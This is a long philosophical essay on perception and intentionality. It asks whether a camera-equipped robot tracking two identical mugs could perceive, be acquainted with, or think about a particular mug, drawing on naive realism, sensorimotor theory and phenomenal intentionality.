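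Cassam's *Tackling Berkeley's Puzzle* examines the closely related question of how experience could give us the idea that objects exist when nobody perceives them. Campbell thinks we can get this idea from experience only if experience has mind-independent objects as parts. Cassam allows that babies and some animals may represent such objects without any concept of mind-independence. But this makes it harder to see how we could get the concept from such experiences, because having it takes much more sophistication. For instance, a person has to understand that someone might discover a new way to find out a mug's shape, and that the mug would have that shape whatever the method showed. They also need some implicit grasp of how solid bodies behave.

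Cassam argues that the relational view has the same difficulty. Gold has the atomic number 79, but even if a lump of gold is part of someone's experience, the experience doesn't give them the concept of an atomic number. Similarly, an experience that contains a mind-independent mug need not give anyone the concept of mind-independence.

The same objection seems to apply to Campbell's argument about dispositions. A mug may ground its dispositions and be part of our experience without the experience giving us the idea of a ground. Campbell could correctly reply that we can see a mug's shape but not gold's atomic number. But his argument also depends on experience revealing the shape as something that explains what the mug does, and the mug's being part of the experience doesn't explain how experience could reveal that. *The Representational vs. the Relational View of Visual Experience* (2010)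 also concludes that Campbell's case against representation fails.

Cassam thinks that experience helps to explain our grasp of mind-independence, even though we don't extract the concept from experience. He also thinks that we show this grasp in how we think and reason. A person shows it by believing that the table in an empty study is still there, or by reasoning that it is the table they saw last week. If this is the right test, the robot could pass part of it. A robot that keeps an entry for a mug while facing the other way, and goes back to the recorded place to fetch it, treats the mug in some respects as something that exists unperceived, though this may or may not amount to reasoning.

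Even if only a relation to the mug itself could explain how we think of it, Campbell would still have to show that the relation has to be conscious, and Pylyshyn's visual indexes suggest that it doesn't. Smithies thinks the indexes cause trouble for Campbell even if human vision doesn't use them, because Campbell's claim is about what could possibly support demonstrative thought.

Campbell could answer that conscious experience reveals what a mug is like, whereas an index connects the visual system to the mug without revealing anything about it. But then whatever consciousness adds to the relation provides the explanation, rather than the relation itself, and Campbell's theory explains little about how consciousness makes this difference.

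### Brewer's acquaintance and other hardware

Bill Brewer's version of naive realism rules out further explanation of this kind. In a passage that Zięba quotes, Brewer calls acquaintance "an unanalysable conscious relation" that our brains and perceptual systems, when they function normally, enable us to have with things. To see a mug is to stand in this relation to it from a certain point of view and in certain circumstances. "Unanalysable" means that we can't explain what the relation is in terms of anything else, such as causes or representations. A neuroscientist can discover what has to happen in a person's brain for them to be acquainted with a mug, but can't explain what acquaintance is by doing so.

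Brewer's statement is about *our* brains. It leaves open whether something else, such as a computer, could enable acquaintance, and the theory provides very little basis for deciding.

Masrour and Beck think the perception relation plausibly supervenes on other relations, which means it can't vary unless they do. So if those other relations are physical, an exact physical copy of a person in exactly the same surroundings would also see the mug. But the robot is not a physical copy of anyone, and we can't tell from supervenience which different physical systems would see it.

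Campbell's analogy of the adjustable glass is slightly more helpful because it describes what the processing has to do. The robot constantly adjusts its exposure, focus and estimates of where things are to suit the scene. If such adjustment were enough, the robot would probably be acquainted with the mug. But the analogy assumes that someone is looking through the glass. A phone camera makes some of the same adjustments, and few people would conclude that it is consciously acquainted with anything.

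In *A Look at French and Phillips' Naïve Realism*, Pautz asks whether the brain only selects which features of the world we perceive or also affects what it is like to perceive them. He imagines two people whose eyes detect the same colour property of a tomato, but whose brains process it differently, so that the tomato looks red to one and orange to the other. French and Phillips can say that the two people perceive the same colour in different ways. Pautz objects that they have then said only that something besides the tomato affects the experience, not what a way of perceiving is. French and Phillips acknowledge that their view is negative in this respect.

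The same gap appears when we ask about machines. A robot's processing might give it an unfamiliar way of perceiving the mug, or no way at all. We can't determine which is true using a theory that doesn't explain what ways of perceiving are.

So Brewer's theory gives the sceptic a condition that the robot may not meet, but no evidence that the robot fails to meet it. The way seeing seems to the perceiver is some evidence that people have this relation, but we can't use it to find out from the outside whether a robot does. Naive realists could add a separate theory of which systems are conscious. That theory would determine whether the robot counts as conscious, and naive realism would explain only what the robot's consciousness consists in, if it has any.

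Zięba thinks this sort of dependence makes primitive acquaintance look unnecessary. If some amount of processing, in the right surroundings, is enough to perceive an object unconsciously, we don't need acquaintance to explain perception. An ordinary scientific theory of consciousness could then explain how perception becomes conscious.

### A relation without consciousness

The philosopher Tom Stoneham found the beginnings of a different theory in works by George Berkeley and G. E. Moore, although Moore rejected it and Berkeley may not have accepted it. On this purely relational theory, when someone sees an envelope, the seeing consists only in a new relation between the person and the envelope. Neither has to change, though the person may change as a result of seeing the envelope. Similarly, a woman can become an aunt when her sister has a baby in another city, even if nothing happens to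 the woman herself.

Once the person sees the envelope, it is available for them to reason about and make judgements about. But the envelope doesn't see the person, so a perceiver must have some property that envelopes lack. Stoneham says that a perceiver must be conscious in general, but need not have any particular experience.

Zięba thinks that even this may be too demanding, because bees and spiders have highly developed perceptual systems but probably lack consciousness. In Zięba's revised version, a perceiver needs only working sense organs. Perception occurs whenever something is within reach of a sense organ, meaning that the thing can affect the perceptual system in a way that lets the system perform its function. The function of vision is to make visible features of the surroundings available for cognition and action.

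On this view, perception ends when light reaches the retina, which is an unusual place to put the boundary between perceiving and thinking. Whatever then happens in the nervous system is an effect of perception, not part of it, and leads to recognition, which consists of judgements about what is in view. No mistakes occur in the senses themselves. Someone who takes a photograph of a mug for a real mug perceives the photograph and misrecognises it.

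The theory was designed to fit the evidence that people can perceive things unconsciously, and can recognise them before consciously seeing them. Neither is surprising if perception doesn't involve consciousness. Zięba argues only that the theory is coherent and deserves serious consideration, not that it is true.

### The demon and the dog

Some odd cases test what "within reach" means. In one, a mug is in front of a person's open eyes in good light, but a demon prevents it from having any effect on them. Zięba says the person doesn't perceive the mug, because they couldn't use it to guide their actions, and Zięba accepts that being able to guide action is a criterion of perception.

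In another case, light from a mug reaches a dog's retinas, but a device temporarily disrupts all later processing, so the dog can't use its eyes to guide anything it does. The theory seems to imply that the dog perceives the mug anyway, since the light has reached a sense organ. Zięba replies that the disruption stops the dog from being a perceiver, so it fails to perceive for the same sort of reason that a rock does.

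This reply may seem inconsistent with what Zięba says about a creature that loses its head an instant after light reaches its retinas. Zięba accepts that this creature perceives, but only until it loses its head. The difference must be that the creature's visual system was ready to use the light when it arrived, while the dog's was not. So the state of the brain helps determine whether there is a perceiver, even if perception does not happen in the brain.

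Each case has a counterpart for the robot, although Zięba does not discuss machines:

| Zięba's case | Does the subject perceive the mug? | A similar case for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A demon blocks every effect of the mug | No | A fault prevents light from affecting the camera's sensor |
| Someone disrupts all processing after the dog's retinas | No | The sensor works, but the software that uses its images is switched off |
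| A creature loses its head just after light reaches its retinas | Yes, for an instant | Someone cuts the camera's cable just after light reaches the sensor |

### Consciousness as access to the mug's qualities

Zięba's explanation of what makes a perception conscious starts from the claim that the things we perceive entirely make up what it is like to perceive them. The white that someone experiences when looking at a mug is therefore the white of the mug, not a quality inside their head. Phenomenal consciousness of the mug is just access consciousness of such qualities. A perception becomes conscious when at least some of these qualities are available for whatever consciousness does.

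On this account, a theory of consciousness needs to explain only how the mug's whiteness becomes available in the right way, not how the brain produces an inner whiteness. Becoming available in that way could be a matter of how the system is organised. Zięba thinks this makes perceptual consciousness less mysterious, but doesn't defend any particular theory of the organisation it needs.

The account makes conscious perception much easier for the robot to achieve. If the colour recorded under label 17 gives the robot's planning and language systems the right kind of access to the mug's whiteness, that is enough for there to be something it is like for the robot to see the mug. The account also seems to rule out a super-blindsighter who has this access to the visible qualities of a line but doesn't consciously experience them.

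The weak point is the claim that objects *entirely* make up what experiences are like. French and Phillips reject it, using the example of a red car that looks red in daylight but orange under a street lamp. The person perceives the same car and the same redness both times, so the way they perceive it must also affect the experience. Pautz adds that similarities between experiences often match similarities between brain states better than they match similarities between the physical properties we detect. If the brain does contribute something, experiencing the mug's whiteness might involve more than having access to it, and the robot could have the access without the rest. Zięba replies that the arguments against the claim are inconclusive.

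### Whether a camera is a sense organ

Under Zięba's definition, whether the robot perceives the mug depends on whether its cameras are sense organs. The definition implies that a sense organ must do more than respond to light. A solar panel responds to light from a mug, but its function is not to make the mug's visible features available for cognition or action. The function of the robot's cameras is much more like that of eyes, since they supply information to the systems that track the mugs and choose what to do.

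It also matters whose organ a camera is. A doorbell camera that sends pictures to a phone makes visitors available to the householder, not to the doorbell. At most, it extends the householder's eyesight. The robot, by contrast, uses its cameras to make its own decisions. It is harder to say whose organ a ceiling camera is when it supplies two robots and a security guard. The example of the dog suggests asking which systems can use the images at the time. If both robots can, the camera might be a sense organ of both. Animals don't normally share eyes, but the definition doesn't seem to rule this out.

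A person who uses a working retinal implant to look at a mug can perceive the mug, even though the implant gets its function from its makers and an eye gets its function from evolution. So the fact that a robot's camera also gets its function from its makers doesn't by itself rule out perception. But the implant serves someone who can already think and act, so it matters more whether the systems that use the robot's images have functions of their own. Tracking theories suggest that this may depend on how the robot learned.

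Those systems must also be capable of something worth calling cognition. An automatic door has a sensor and opens when someone approaches, but it hardly seems to perceive the visitor. Zięba can exclude the door by distinguishing actions from reflexes. Perception guides an action through a judgement about what is there, and the door makes no judgements.

It is less clear whether the robot does. Zięba mentions Travis's distinction between detecting things of a certain kind and recognising them. To detect mugs, a system only has to separate them from other things, but to recognise one it has to know what counts as a mug in the circumstances. A paper cup might count when someone wants coffee, but not when they are sorting crockery. A robot that adjusts to such differences has a better claim to make judgements than one that sorts every image in the same way. Zięba doesn't require a perceptual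 judgement to use concepts, so the standard for making one may be quite low.

### Whether this is still a theory of perception

Several referees told Zięba that the theory seems to be about something other than perception. It implies that perception can occur without any brain activity, and that scientists who study visual processing are not studying perception. It also seems to imply that eyes see, whereas we would normally say that people see with their eyes.

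Zięba replies that it is the person who perceives, though the eyes play an essential role. Scientists can study perception through its effects on the brain. Zięba admits that it may sound strange to say that a headless creature perceived something for an instant, but thinks it sounds strange only if we already assume that perception happens in the perceiver, which the theory rejects.

These replies show that the theory is consistent, but it may still describe only an *opportunity* to perceive. Someone who searches a table for their keys and misses them will usually say that they didn't see the keys. Zięba would have to say that they perceived the keys without recognising them. We do sometimes talk this way, as when we tell a driver "you must have seen that sign", but this isn't obviously the more basic use of "see".

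What the robot can think about depends less on the word than on what the relation provides. Zięba's relation puts things within reach of thought, which is one reasonable meaning of "available". But when the robot faces the table, both mugs are within reach of its cameras in the same way, just as every face is in view at Campbell's crowded dinner. The relation therefore can't explain how a thought could be about the left mug and not the right one. Brewer's relation has the same limitation, since someone who looks at the table is acquainted with both mugs. Campbell adds conscious attention to single one out. If the relation doesn't have to be conscious, a tracker that keeps label 17 on the left mug might single it out instead.

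## Presence as skilled access to the object

Someone who looks at a mug from the front can't see its back, yet they seem to see a whole mug. The back sends them no light, so its presence isn't explained by saying that the mug is part of their experience or within reach of their eyes. The philosopher Alva Noë thinks the back is present to them because they have the practical skill to bring it into view. If presence comes from skill, a robot that moves its cameras might be able to acquire that skill.

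### The hidden side of a tomato

Noë calls this the problem of perceptual presence. In *Perceptual Presence*, Leddington (2009) explains it with a tomato. Seeing a tomato is like seeing a whole tomato, but also like seeing a suitably placed piece of one, and it is puzzling how a single experience can be like both. In *Naïve realism and sensorimotor theory*, Kim (2024) discusses another of Noë's examples, in which a cat sits behind a picket fence. We see only the parts that show between the slats, but we seem to see one whole cat.

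Kim argues that the hidden parts affect the experience itself. Suppose what looks like an apple on a desk is really a flat picture. Someone who walks round it, discovers this and returns to the same spot will no longer see a solid apple, although the light reaching their eyes hasn't changed. Some illusions persist after people discover them. The inside of a mask, for example, often still looks like a solid face to people who know it is hollow. But when knowledge changes how the picture looks, something other than the visible side must be contributing to the experience.

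Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, described such experiences about a century before Noë. In Kim's summary, Husserl held that perception gives us an object's facing side "fully" and its hidden sides "emptily". We anticipate the hidden sides, and as we walk round the object, what we see either fulfils those anticipations or doesn't. Each new view hides other parts, so perception always gives us some of the object emptily.

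What Husserl called "bodily presence" is much the same as Kriegel's presence phenomenology, the feeling that a thing is there. An imagined mug lacks it, even if we imagine the mug as complete and solid. So a theory could explain why a mug seems whole without explaining why it seems to be there.

### What the perceiver has to know

According to Noë, someone looking out of a window has a sense of a richly detailed scene without seeming to take in all the detail in an instant. The detail seems to be available, much as a website's contents are available to someone who hasn't opened every page. Noë rejects the idea that seeing is like taking a snapshot, with every detail sharp at once.

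In a passage that Leddington quotes, Noë says that this access rests on "familiarity with the ways sensory stimulation changes as we move". Someone with this familiarity is ready for more of the mug's left side to appear as they lean left, and for the mug to fill more of their view as they lean forward. The knowledge is practical and implicit, so they needn't be able to put it into words. Kim contrasts this account with the suggestions that we infer or imagine what the hidden side is like. We don't seem to infer this, and babies and other animals can apparently see solid objects without much ability to reason or imagine.

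Noë extends the account to the side of the mug that faces us. We can't take in all its colour and detail at once, so it too is present as something we could explore by moving our eyes or our attention. On this view, the front and back differ only in how easily we can access them.

Suppose a robot's memory contains the entry "if the camera moves to the left, a handle will appear". There are two reasons to deny that this amounts to practical knowledge. The entry looks like a statement of fact, and a person can memorise facts about cycling without being able to ride. Kim also notes that sensorimotor theorists meant to use practical understanding to explain what other theories explain with internal representations, and the entry is an internal representation.

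But a cyclist's nervous system presumably stores something about how a bicycle responds to leaning, and this is part of the cyclist's skill because it controls how they ride. By the same standard, the robot's entry could be part of a skill if it guides the robot's movements and changes when it proves wrong. An entry that nothing uses would not count. Noë doesn't propose this test, and someone who thinks skill excludes representation would reject it.

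### The robot looks for the handle

Suppose the handle of the left mug points away from the example robot's cameras. The robot has learned, by moving its cameras around many mugs, to predict how an image will change with each movement. It predicts that if it circles to the left, a handle will appear at the mug's left edge, and when it moves, the handle appears there.

One success shows little, because a robot could have stored the fact that mugs have handles. Variations on the test are more informative. If someone turns the mug while the cameras stay still, the robot should not treat the change as a result of its own movement. If the handle has broken off, the robot should detect the mismatch and update its record of the mug. If its task is to lift the mug by the handle, it should look for the handle without being specifically told to.

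A network that learned only from recorded video might predict the next view just as accurately. But the camera movements in the video were not its own, and it can't use its predictions to look at anything. This difference matters on Noë's account because the skill concerns the effects of the perceiver's own movements. A sceptic who says that machines move their cameras without practical mastery would struggle to defend that claim about a robot that passed all these tests.

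### Whether looks lead to a particular thing

Leddington accepts that Noë may have solved the puzzle about the whole tomato, but argues that, on Noë's account, we are not in direct contact with the tomato. Noë says that, strictly speaking, we see only the tomato's surface, but that seeing the surface is a way of seeing the tomato, just as holding someone's hand is a way of holding them.

Leddington concludes that people who talk about seeing a tomato's surface are really talking about noticing a *look*, which isn't a part of anything. Leddington objects to defining the surface as the part that stimulates the eye, because when a baseball breaks a window, we say that the baseball broke it, not that part of the baseball did. Defining the surface as whatever would change the experience if it were missing would include the legs of the table under the tomato, because without them the tomato would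 fall.

The baseball example bears more on how we describe causes than on which parts of a tomato are in view. But Leddington's main objection doesn't depend on it. Different things can share a look, so it is unclear how encountering a look could be our way of encountering one particular tomato. Noë replies that looks are real properties that depend on the object, the light and the perceiver's position. Leddington agrees that looks are real, but thinks it more natural to say that we notice a tomato's look by seeing the tomato. If Noë starts with looks instead, his account risks becoming phenomenalism, the view that we are aware only of appearances and build our idea of lasting objects from how appearances change.

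The robot's two mugs make the problem worse, because they look the same from every side. A robot that has mastered how one mug's appearance changes has the same expectations about the other, provided they face the same way. It can send its camera round only the left mug, but to do so it must already have singled that mug out. Skill might therefore explain why the robot treats something as a whole mug, but label 17, or some other link to the object, would have to explain why it is this mug rather than the other.

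Kim also thinks that looks are too general, and combines Noë's theory with naive realism to solve the problem. On the combined view, we are acquainted with the parts of an apple that are in view and anticipate how the hidden parts would appear. Acquaintance ties the experience to a particular apple. The front and back of the apple are then present in different ways, not just to different degrees. If someone walks round the apple and finds it half-eaten, they are surprised because what they anticipated conflicts with what they are now acquainted with. In a hallucination, we anticipate appearances without being acquainted with an object.

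Kim says that neither acquaintance nor anticipation is more basic than the other, but acquaintance alone seems to explain *which* thing the perceiver is aware of. Kim sometimes describes acquaintance as acquaintance with a part of an object and sometimes as acquaintance with a look, such as the elliptical look of a tilted coin. If it is acquaintance with a look, Leddington's objection applies again. If it is acquaintance with a part, Kim has to answer Leddington's question about how much of the object that part includes.

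The combined view requires more of the robot than Noë's does. The robot would have to correctly anticipate the handle and also be acquainted with the front of the mug.

### Agents that find objects by moving

The robot's engineers trained it on mugs, so they had already decided what the objects were. In *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience*, Laflaquière and Hemion (2016) asked whether an agent could discover objects without prior knowledge of the world or of its own body. Their simulated agent moves a sensor and records which sensation follows which movement.

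The method relies on the fact that the parts of a rigid object move together. Someone looking at the cap of a bottle can always find the label by looking a certain distance down, wherever the bottle is. What they find by looking to one side of the bottle depends on where it stands. Laflaquière and Hemion therefore define an object as a set of sensory states, with movements between them, that satisfies this condition:

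P(sᵢ, Δmᵢⱼ, sⱼ) ≥ α

The left-hand side is the probability that an agent in sensory state sᵢ will reach state sⱼ by making the movement Δmᵢⱼ. The threshold α is high, though it has to be lower when the sensors are noisy.

In the first simulation, the world was a row of 150 cells, each with a value from 1 to 10. The object was a block of 40 cells that kept its values wherever it went, and the sensor read three cells at a time. The program moved the object to a random position 350 times, and the agent explored the row after each move. In the agent's records, seven states with completely reliable links between them belonged to the object. A second group of states belonged to the background. The background never changed, but the object sometimes covered part of it, so the links in this group were less reliable. When the background had a 5% chance of changing each time, its links became weak,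 while the object's stayed strong.

A second simulation used a grid of 50 by 50 cells and three square objects that could overlap. The agent's records separated all three.

These results show that an agent can learn to group sensations into objects without being told what an object is. They also show that the grouping depends on what has changed in the agent's experience, since a background that never changed looked much like another object. But the objects were flat and never rotated, and in the second simulation they were all in full view at the start. Laflaquière and Hemion leave solid objects with hidden faces to later work, so their simulations don't address the puzzle of the tomato.

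Identical objects would cause a further difficulty. Laflaquière and Hemion point out that several objects can produce the same sensation, so the agent would need a way to decide which object a sensation belongs to. Without one, two identical mugs would probably produce a single network of links. The agent would have learned something about a kind of thing but would have no separate record of each mug.

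Engineers have since built larger systems that learn to predict their surroundings and use the predictions to plan. Nagarjuna and Karnam (2026) object in *The Sensation Modulating Network* that such systems build their models from outside, for example from pictures taken by someone else's camera. This objection hardly applies to a robot that learned by moving its own cameras.

Nagarjuna and Karnam propose that an agent is directed at something when it can stop, hold contact with that thing and return to it. They tested this on a simulated body whose joints are moved by opposing, muscle-like pulls. The body held contact with an object for up to 1.51 seconds and returned to it about five times. A comparison body that moved in a fixed rhythm held contact for 0.26 seconds.

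Nagarjuna and Karnam's comparison is good evidence that the holding mechanism works, but poor evidence that holding a contact makes a state *about* the thing held. They chose holding as their measure of directedness, then compared a body designed to hold with one that was not. They argue that the body differs from a thermostat because holding uses energy and because the body can break off contact and return to it. But a clamp with a timer and a battery could do something similar. They also state that they did not measure phenomenology.

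Nagarjuna and Karnam think that an object must have at least two properties detected by different senses, such as hardness and warmth in the same place. So far, the body in their simulation responds only to resistance. They haven't yet shown it responding to an object in this full sense, because an early version relied on features that they had defined by hand.

Even this step would give the agent only a kind of thing, such as something hard and warm. Nagarjuna and Karnam argue that agents learn to distinguish individual things later, once they grasp that two things can't be in one place at the same time. This may be true of counting and deliberately re-identifying objects, but it fits less well with Pylyshyn's account of vision, in which visual indexes pick out individual objects before the perceiver classifies them.

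### Presence or competent interaction

A sceptic could accept that the robot has every skill Noë describes and still deny that the mug is present to it, because there may be nothing it is like for the robot to find the handle and lift the mug.

Leddington reports that an earlier version of Noë's theory, developed with Kevin O'Regan, started from sensory stimulation and added practical knowledge. This left it unclear why the combination should feel like anything. Noë later chose to start from sensations or appearances and so, in his words, "to take a little bit of consciousness for granted". The later version may explain how a conscious perceiver's experience can include more than the visible side of an object, but it doesn't explain how a robot without any experience could acquire some by learning to predict handles.

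O'Regan's own criteria seem easier for a machine to meet. In Kim's summary, O'Regan distinguishes conscious perception from other processes by four features:

- sensory input changes when the body moves
- the surroundings also affect those changes
- sudden changes seize the perceiver's attention
- the surroundings contain more detail than thought or language can capture.

None of these four criteria mentions life, and the example robot could plausibly meet them all. But a security camera that swivels towards movement comes close to meeting them, and few people would call it conscious. The criteria may work better for distinguishing perception from other states in a creature that is already conscious.

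### Whether something must matter to the machine

Noë is much stricter about machines than his theory of perception might suggest. In his 2024 essay *Rage against the machine*, he argues that computers don't think and don't even *do* anything. Someone learning the piano has to struggle with the instrument, and music comes partly from that struggle. Similarly, people question and change their language as they use it. Computers make moves in games that people invented, but they have no concerns of their own. Noë claims that without disturbance there would be no goals, no world and no consciousness.

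In the essay, Noë clearly holds that something must matter to a thinker, but it is less clear whether he holds that a thinker must have a living body. He quotes the philosopher of biology Hans Jonas, who thought that having a world begins with irritability, but doesn't argue that only living things can be disturbed. An article that Noë wrote with Muñoz, Bernacer and Thompson emphasizes biology more. According to Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, the article argues that language models cannot replicate the biological foundation of human intelligence because they have no bodies. In the summary of a lecture for the Stanford Humanities Center's *Love and Consciousness* (2025), Noë places consciousness among feeling, longing, striving and coping, and calls love and consciousness "life's work".

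The example robot has a body, though not a living one. A missing handle disturbs its predictions, but it loses nothing if it never finds the handle. Nagarjuna and Karnam acknowledge the same limitation in their own agent, whose survival doesn't yet depend on what it does. They plan a version that needs energy and can die.

*Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that embodiment requires an agent to resist its own destruction and to keep renegotiating the function and design of its body. On this view, a computer program that can't move through space might be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. So adding cameras and an arm would not give a machine what Noë thinks it lacks, but being made of metal wouldn't rule it out. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* ties consciousness more closely to life, but accepts that conscious machines become more plausible as AI becomes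 more life-like.

Functionalists can reply that having concerns is a matter of organisation. If a machine monitors and protects its own condition, and changes plans that threaten it, then some things matter to the machine in the same sense that they matter to a simple animal. Noë could object that engineers chose what the machine protects, but sheepdogs have concerns of their own even though breeders shape what they care about.

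Siddharth Muthukrishnan, writing on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2024), also questions how demanding the essay's standard for thought and action is. He takes Noë to assume that nothing thinks or acts unless its actions are inseparable from reflection on why and how to perform them, and objects that much human activity would fail this test. Someone who absent-mindedly picks up a mug, for example, isn't reflecting on how people ought to pick up mugs. Noë can answer that such reflection need only be possible, since he writes that human activity is always at least potentially open to conflict. But then a machine would need only the capacity for such reflection, and the essay doesn't show that no machine could have it.

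A different argument claims that no computer could have the kind of skill that lets people cope with the world. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs this argument from work by Landgrebe and Smith in order to oppose it:

1. Computers cannot adequately model some complex systems.
2. People cope with the world.
3. If our brains are computers, we can cope only by adequately modelling some of those systems.
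4. So our brains are not computers.

The robot example suggests a reason to doubt the third step. To carry a full mug, the robot doesn't need to predict exactly how the coffee will move. It can tilt the mug slightly, look at the result and correct its grip. Sensorimotor theorists emphasise this sort of coupling with the world, and an ordinary computer program can control it.

The right organisation could therefore be enough to give a machine the skill, and perhaps also something at stake. If Noë means that the machine must also *feel* what is at stake, he is requiring consciousness as well as skill.

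## Theories that ground directedness in consciousness

If a machine can think only when something matters to it, and mattering involves feeling, then a thinking machine needs consciousness as well as skill. Some philosophers give consciousness a much larger role, as the source of all original intentionality. On their view, a robot without experiences has no thoughts about anything, so it can't think about a mug, however well it tracks the mug.

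### Three versions of the theory

A state has phenomenal intentionality if it is about something purely because of what it is like to be in that state. Someone who has an experience as of a red cube thereby represents a red cube, whatever caused the experience. Kriegel, in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, compares this idea with tracking theories. Both are accounts of how intentionality first arises, after which words, paintings and traffic signs can derive theirs from it. Tracking theorists think it first arises when a state tracks something in the right way, while phenomenal intentionality theorists think it first arises with a certain kind of experience.

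The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three claims:

- **Weak:** some intentional states have phenomenal intentionality.
- **Moderate:** every intentional state either has phenomenal intentionality or gets its content at least partly from states that have it.
- **Strong:** every intentional state has phenomenal intentionality.

Most defenders accept the moderate claim, and "phenomenal intentionality theory" usually refers to it. The moderate and strong claims differ on cases such as the belief that grass is green, which people keep while they are thinking about lunch. John Searle treats this belief as a disposition to have conscious thoughts about grass, and holds that those thoughts give the belief its content. Defenders of the strong claim, such as David Pitt, deny that the person is in any state with that content until they consciously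 think that grass is green.

The weak claim does not rule out intentional states in the robot with two white mugs, since unconscious states could have intentionality from some other source. Under the moderate claim, the robot's label 17 can be about the left mug only in a borrowed way, through the conscious thoughts of its engineers. However, the moderate claim as the encyclopedia defines it covers only intentional states that actually exist, so it leaves open whether some possible being could have intentionality independent of consciousness.

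A sceptic who wants to rule out original intentionality in every possible unconscious machine needs a claim about what intentionality is. In *The Role of Valence in Intentionality*, Anderson (2017) attributes such a claim to George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson, namely that a state has content of its own only if the subject is, or could be, consciously aware of that content.

### Experience and accuracy

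Charles Siewert's argument for the weak claim starts with an ordinary experience in which it looks to someone as if there is an X-shaped thing in front of them. The way things look to them is accurate if there is an X there and inaccurate if there isn't. Siewert argues that how things seem to the person is enough to make them right or wrong in this way. Nobody has to interpret the experience first, whereas the owners of a drinks machine have to decide what its states mean. Anything that makes a person accurate or inaccurate is an intentional feature.

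The philosopher Brie Gertler objects that experience and accuracy would go together just as reliably if intentionality gave rise to experience rather than the reverse. Many tracking theorists think it does. On their view, to see an X is to be in a state that tracks Xs and meets some further conditions, and what the state tracks explains what it is like to see one. Siewert has replied to Gertler, but the fact that experiences can be accurate doesn't by itself favour either view.

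A tracking theorist could also accept Siewert's conclusion, because it allows that unconscious states can be right or wrong too. A frog that snaps at a pellet may be making a mistake whether or not it is conscious. To reach the moderate claim, a defender has to show that only consciousness could make a state capable of being right or wrong.

### Experience and definite content

The argument from determinacy tries to show this, starting from a puzzle by the philosopher W. V. Quine. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as legs and ears still joined to the rest. The rabbit and its parts reflect the same light and prompt the same behaviour, so it is hard to see which physical fact could make someone's thought be about the rabbit rather than its parts. The same problem arises for the robot, since a gripper that lifts a mug also lifts the mug's undetached parts.

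Saul Kripke raised a similar puzzle about arithmetic, using an invented operation called quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

The function quus gives the same results as plus for smaller numbers but different results for larger ones. If someone has never added the larger numbers, nothing they have done shows that they mean plus rather than quus by "plus". More practice would not help. Pautz explains in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* that we can define variants of quus that differ from plus only for numbers too large for any person to compute.

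Graham, Horgan and Tienson think we obviously do mean plus and think about rabbits, so if the physical facts leave this open, something else must settle it. They propose that what it is like to think about a rabbit differs from what it is like to think about undetached rabbit parts.

This proposal requires cognitive phenomenology, a feel that belongs to thinking itself and not to any accompanying images or inner speech. Horgan and Tienson support it with sentences such as "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The words sound the same on both readings, but understanding them seems different on each. Critics attribute the difference to imagery. Robert Wilson reports having the thought that George Bush was president on two occasions. Images of a televised speech came with the thought the first time, but Wilson noticed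 nothing distinctive the second time.

Tracking theorists reply that they have answers to Quine and Kripke. Pautz points out that Graham, Horgan and Tienson give no general reason why all such answers must fail and don't refute them one at a time. He agrees that the record of tracking theories is a "dismal failure", but argues that their failure would not show that we need cognitive phenomenology, because ordinary sensory experience might be enough when combined with the roles our states play.

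To test this, Pautz imagines people who share our sensory experiences, language and behaviour but lack any extra feel of thinking. The defenders must show that these people's thoughts would be much less definite than ours. Yet these people would insist as confidently as we do that their thoughts are definite. If they could be wrong about that, our own confidence is weak evidence for the argument's starting point.

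If, as the argument claims, consciousness settles what we think about and the totality of physical facts does not, then consciousness is not physical. A defender can avoid this conclusion by holding that consciousness itself consists in tracking, in which case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, both theories could be true. But then the defender also faces the puzzles about rabbits and quus. The combined view would also support the case for the robot, since tracking mugs in the right way would make it conscious of them.

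### Strawson's robots

In *Real Intentionality v.2*, the philosopher Galen Strawson applies the demand for definite content to machines. He describes three robots, none of which has any experiences. Engineers programmed the first, Luke, to travel round a room full of coloured shapes, pick up only the purple pyramids and drop them in a box, which replenishes its energy. The second, Fluke, is physically identical to Luke but came into existence by cosmic accident, so its states could not get any meaning from an engineer's purposes. The third learns the task.

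In an earlier draft, *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, Strawson allows that these robots' states can be about the shapes they collect, in the broad sense in which a photograph is about its subject and tree rings are about past climate. Such states may even have everything they need for intentionality except experience, but Strawson reserves the word "intentionality" for conscious states.

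One reason for this is that aboutness in the broad sense is everywhere. Every effect carries information about its cause, so the flight of a football is about the kick. Strawson considers several ways to separate the robots from the football and rejects them all:

- **Evolved function.** If only evolution can supply aboutness, an accidental duplicate of a person could never think about anything, which Strawson finds incredible.
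- **The capacity to misrepresent.** A particle might enter a state that it normally enters only when it meets a particle of another kind. That could count as misrepresentation too.
- **Usefulness to the system.** We can imagine a conscious "Pure Observer" that represents the world, sometimes wrongly, but never acts, so its representations have no bearing on its survival.

A tracking theorist can answer that no process selected the football's flight for carrying information about the kick. Strawson replies that selection makes no deep difference in the story of the universe. This objection is weak, because the difference between a heart and a stone may not be deep in that sense either. The accidental duplicate and the Pure Observer are more serious problems, although Millikan accepts that an accidental duplicate would have no thoughts.

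Strawson's other reason is a version of the distance problem, in which an unconscious state would be about all of its causes at once. Suppose engineers train a robot in a simulator until it reliably enters a certain state when a simulated pyramid appears, then move it to a real room with the same layout. The state wasn't about real pyramids before the move. Strawson argues that in any sense in which the move could make it about pyramids, it would be equally about the signals reaching the robot's control system.

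This is plausible at the moment of the move, but less so later. If the robot keeps learning in the real room, where only real pyramids recharge it, its states could acquire the function of carrying information about pyramids.

Strawson thinks people avoid the problem because of what their experience is like. Someone's thought about a glass in front of them is about the glass, not the light coming from it, because they *take* the experience to be of a glass, and this taking is part of the experience. When asked how experience can settle this, Strawson answers that it "just can". But taking an experience to be of a glass already looks like a case of directedness, so the answer doesn't yet explain how directedness is possible. Strawson thinks there is nothing further to explain.

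### How much of the dispute is verbal

Strawson claims to agree on every matter of fact with people who say robots have intentionality. The earlier draft accepts that the choice of words may be a preference, but adds that it marks an important difference in nature.

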